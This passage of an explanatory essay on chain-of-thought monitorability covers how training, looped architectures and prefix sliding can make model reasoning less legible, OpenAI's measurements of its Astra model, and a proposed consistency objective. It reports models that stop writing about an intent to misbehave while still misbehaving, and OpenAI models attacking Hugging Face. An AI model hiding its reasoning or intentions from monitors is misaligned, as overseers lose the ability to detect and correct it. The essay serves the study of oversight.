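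But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, a model could have learned in training that it cares about ceilings and recalled this when asked. Similarly, a woman can know that she likes high ceilings without remembering how she chose between two flats. To test whether a model can report a particular piece of reasoning, researchers could disable one of its two routes to 95 and see whether its explanation changed to match.

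## How does training change what the written reasoning reveals?

Suppose a model in training tries four times to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In the first attempt, it works out the third side and adds the three sides. In the second, it writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm without comment. In the third, it writes only "5, 12, 13, so 30". In the fourth, it makes a mistake and answers 33 cm. A program that checks only the final answer gives the first three attempts a reward of 1 and the fourth 0, and training then makes text like the first three more probable.

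This reward doesn't distinguish a careful account from a garbled or bare one. It indirectly favours correct intermediate results, because an error that feeds into the sum loses the reward. But no later step depends on a remark about why the model chose a method, so that remark can be false without affecting the reward.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace many failures of language models to training that scores each response on its own. Whether an account is faithful depends partly on what the model would have done if the question had been different, and no single response shows that. "I chose this hotel because it is cheaper" reads the same whether the price decided the choice or the model always picks the first hotel on the list.

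### Training on results

Developers usually measure *monitorability* rather than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer, often another language model, can tell what a model did from its chain of thought or other evidence. An incomplete chain of thought can still contain the information the observer needs.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at the largest scale of the time did not seem to make models much harder to monitor on average, and models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the chains got shorter during training and gave monitors less information. In Chen and colleagues' training experiment, rewarding results made a model mention hints more often, but only up to a point, which suggests that such training has a limited benefit.

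OpenAI also found that a small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. Running the small model this way costs more, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax".

Training on results can also change the language of a chain of thought. In a forum discussion of *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a commenter quotes an OpenAI model that had dropped many common words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The commenter guesses that the model had learned to save space. A comment on *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming* discusses the invented word "autop", which OpenAI's o3 model used in "autop-run" to mean something like a test harness, the software that runs a program's tests. The word was almost absent early in reinforcement learning but,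 like other unusual terms, became much more common as training went on.

A reader can fill in the words missing from the first example, but can work out "autop" only by comparing many uses of it. Neither example is necessarily unfaithful, but both make a chain of thought harder to read. Commenters picked out both examples, so they are evidence that such language occurs, but not that it is common.

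### Training on the text

Developers can also reward or penalise the content of a model's chain of thought. Baker and co-authors at OpenAI found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the chain can make a model stop writing about its intention to misbehave while it continues to misbehave.

A pupil who lost marks whenever she wrote "I guessed" would soon stop writing it, but she might go on guessing. Similarly, if training rewards the text of a model's reasoning, the model can earn the reward by changing only its wording.

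The obvious precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the grader. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the company's guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

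OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. Indirect pressure is still possible because the same parameters produce the chain and the answer, so training a model to write its answers in a certain way may also change how it reasons in text.

### Reasoning outside words

A developer can also change a model's design so that it needs to write less. In a *looped transformer*, activations pass through the same block of layers several times. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs a block of 20 of them four times. Its activations then pass through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers per token, twice as many as without the loop. This would roughly double the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure, which is the amount of step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down.

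Companies have commercial reasons to build looped models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train a model on another company's output. Looped models can still write a chain of thought, although Kahn writes that the final answer is the only text they produce. The loop lets a model do more computation between written tokens, so it may need to write down fewer of its steps.

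In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that they had limited the loops so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki expected that monitoring chains of thought could become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

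Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

Another technique, Prefix Sliding, keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens in between. Kahn groups it with loops as a threat to the chain of thought. It seems less serious than loops, because the model writes the discarded tokens in words, and a developer could save a copy before they are dropped.

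### Astra's shorter chains

OpenAI tested how much Astra's chains reveal by having another model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score, g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the others.

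With access only to the chain of thought, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to "shorter, less informative CoTs", some of which were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of equal length.

The gap didn't close in a test that paired a health question with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion, much as in the hint tests. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's. Young found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose reasoning texts mentioned hints far more often than their answers did. Someone who wants to know what influenced a model therefore has to read both its reasoning and its answer.

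Astra also has less need than Sol to write out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without a chain of thought. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's answers depend more on its written steps when a task is hard for it, so as models improve, they will need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks.

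OpenAI also measures *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its chain, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The company considered this good because a text is better evidence of a process if its writer can't easily reshape it. Astra's higher score shows that it can control its chain when told to, but not that it does so without instruction. OpenAI also reports that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

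Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models, and Astra got better at answering without a chain as this control increased. OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September but was "quite confident" that changes in architecture were not responsible.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported a broader study of both abilities. Models that predicted the next token better before reinforcement learning also reasoned better without a chain, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the chain. The September statement about architecture concerned control, so the two reports don't conflict, but architecture can still reduce what a chain reveals by making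 the chain less necessary. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains as they scale.

### Training a chain to give the real reasons

None of these kinds of training rewards a chain of thought for being true. Pres and colleagues propose an objective that does, by comparing what a model says about its decision with what it does when the deciding factor changes. Suppose a user asks which of two hotels to book, the Alder at £90 or the Birch at £120.

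1. The model writes that price decides it, and picks the Alder.
2. The training program raises the Alder's price to £150 and asks again.
3. If the model now picks the Birch, its behaviour matches its stated reason, and the pair of answers scores 0.
4. If it still picks the Alder, the pair scores –1.

In the paper's notation, φ is this score. Training for consistency alone could make a model useless, so one version of the method adds the score to the ordinary objective, *L*:

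maximise *L* + λ × (average of φ)

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. If the model contradicts its stated reasons in 3 of 10 tests, the average of φ is –0.3, and with λ = 2 the penalty is 0.6.

Rewarding consistency between a model's explanations and its choices is much better than rewarding convincing prose, because a fluent but false reason loses points. However, a model can raise its score by changing either its explanations or its choices. A model that always cited price and always picked the cheapest hotel would be perfectly consistent but a poor adviser. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training can produce such solutions and that consistency may reduce performance somewhat. They recommend also training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

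The objective as stated also has a gap, because it changes only the factors that the chain mentions. A model that chooses partly by price but also favours whichever hotel comes first could pass the price test every time without disclosing the second preference. To catch this, the program would also have to change things the chain doesn't mention, such as the order of the hotels, and penalise the model if its answer changed. Hint tests do this for cues that researchers think of in advance.

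This approach is also in tension with the advice to keep graders away from chains, since a grader has to read the chain to identify the factor it names. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models as judges. A lenient judge might accept a vague reason such as "overall value", which fits almost any choice, and training would then favour vagueness. This risk should be smaller when the score depends mostly on the model's second choice, which is recorded directly.

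Pres and colleagues argue for this objective but do not report that it makes chains more faithful. The closest measured result comes from Yu and colleagues, who rewarded a small model for chains whose order mattered and found that it acknowledged hints more often. Training for consistency can also make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear, as it did in an experiment by Africa and Mani that Pres and colleagues cite.

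### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and co-authors, including Pachocki, argued that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. They called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Reading chains of thought can be valuable even if not every chain is faithful. When a task is too long for one forward pass, some of the work has to go through the text, where people can read it. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the chain did substantially better than those that saw only a model's actions. Actions alone may not show whether a mistake was honest or deliberate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company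 Hugging Face in July 2026. Nwadike and colleagues give a reason unrelated to misbehaviour: written steps let researchers find where a model's solution went wrong.

A readable chain may reassure people more than it should. A ban on loops would keep more of the reasoning in words, but the words could still be inaccurate, as they were in the readable chains about the patient's opinion. A company that gives up cheaper designs also bears the cost alone unless its competitors do the same, which is why Kokotajlo wants a common standard.

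Preservation also may not work for long. If better prediction alone reduces a model's need to write, chains will reveal less even if no developer grades them or adds loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, but adds that Astra's results show the importance of auditing methods that don't rely on the chain.

In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until their ability to monitor models reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He also expects current auditing methods to degrade further.
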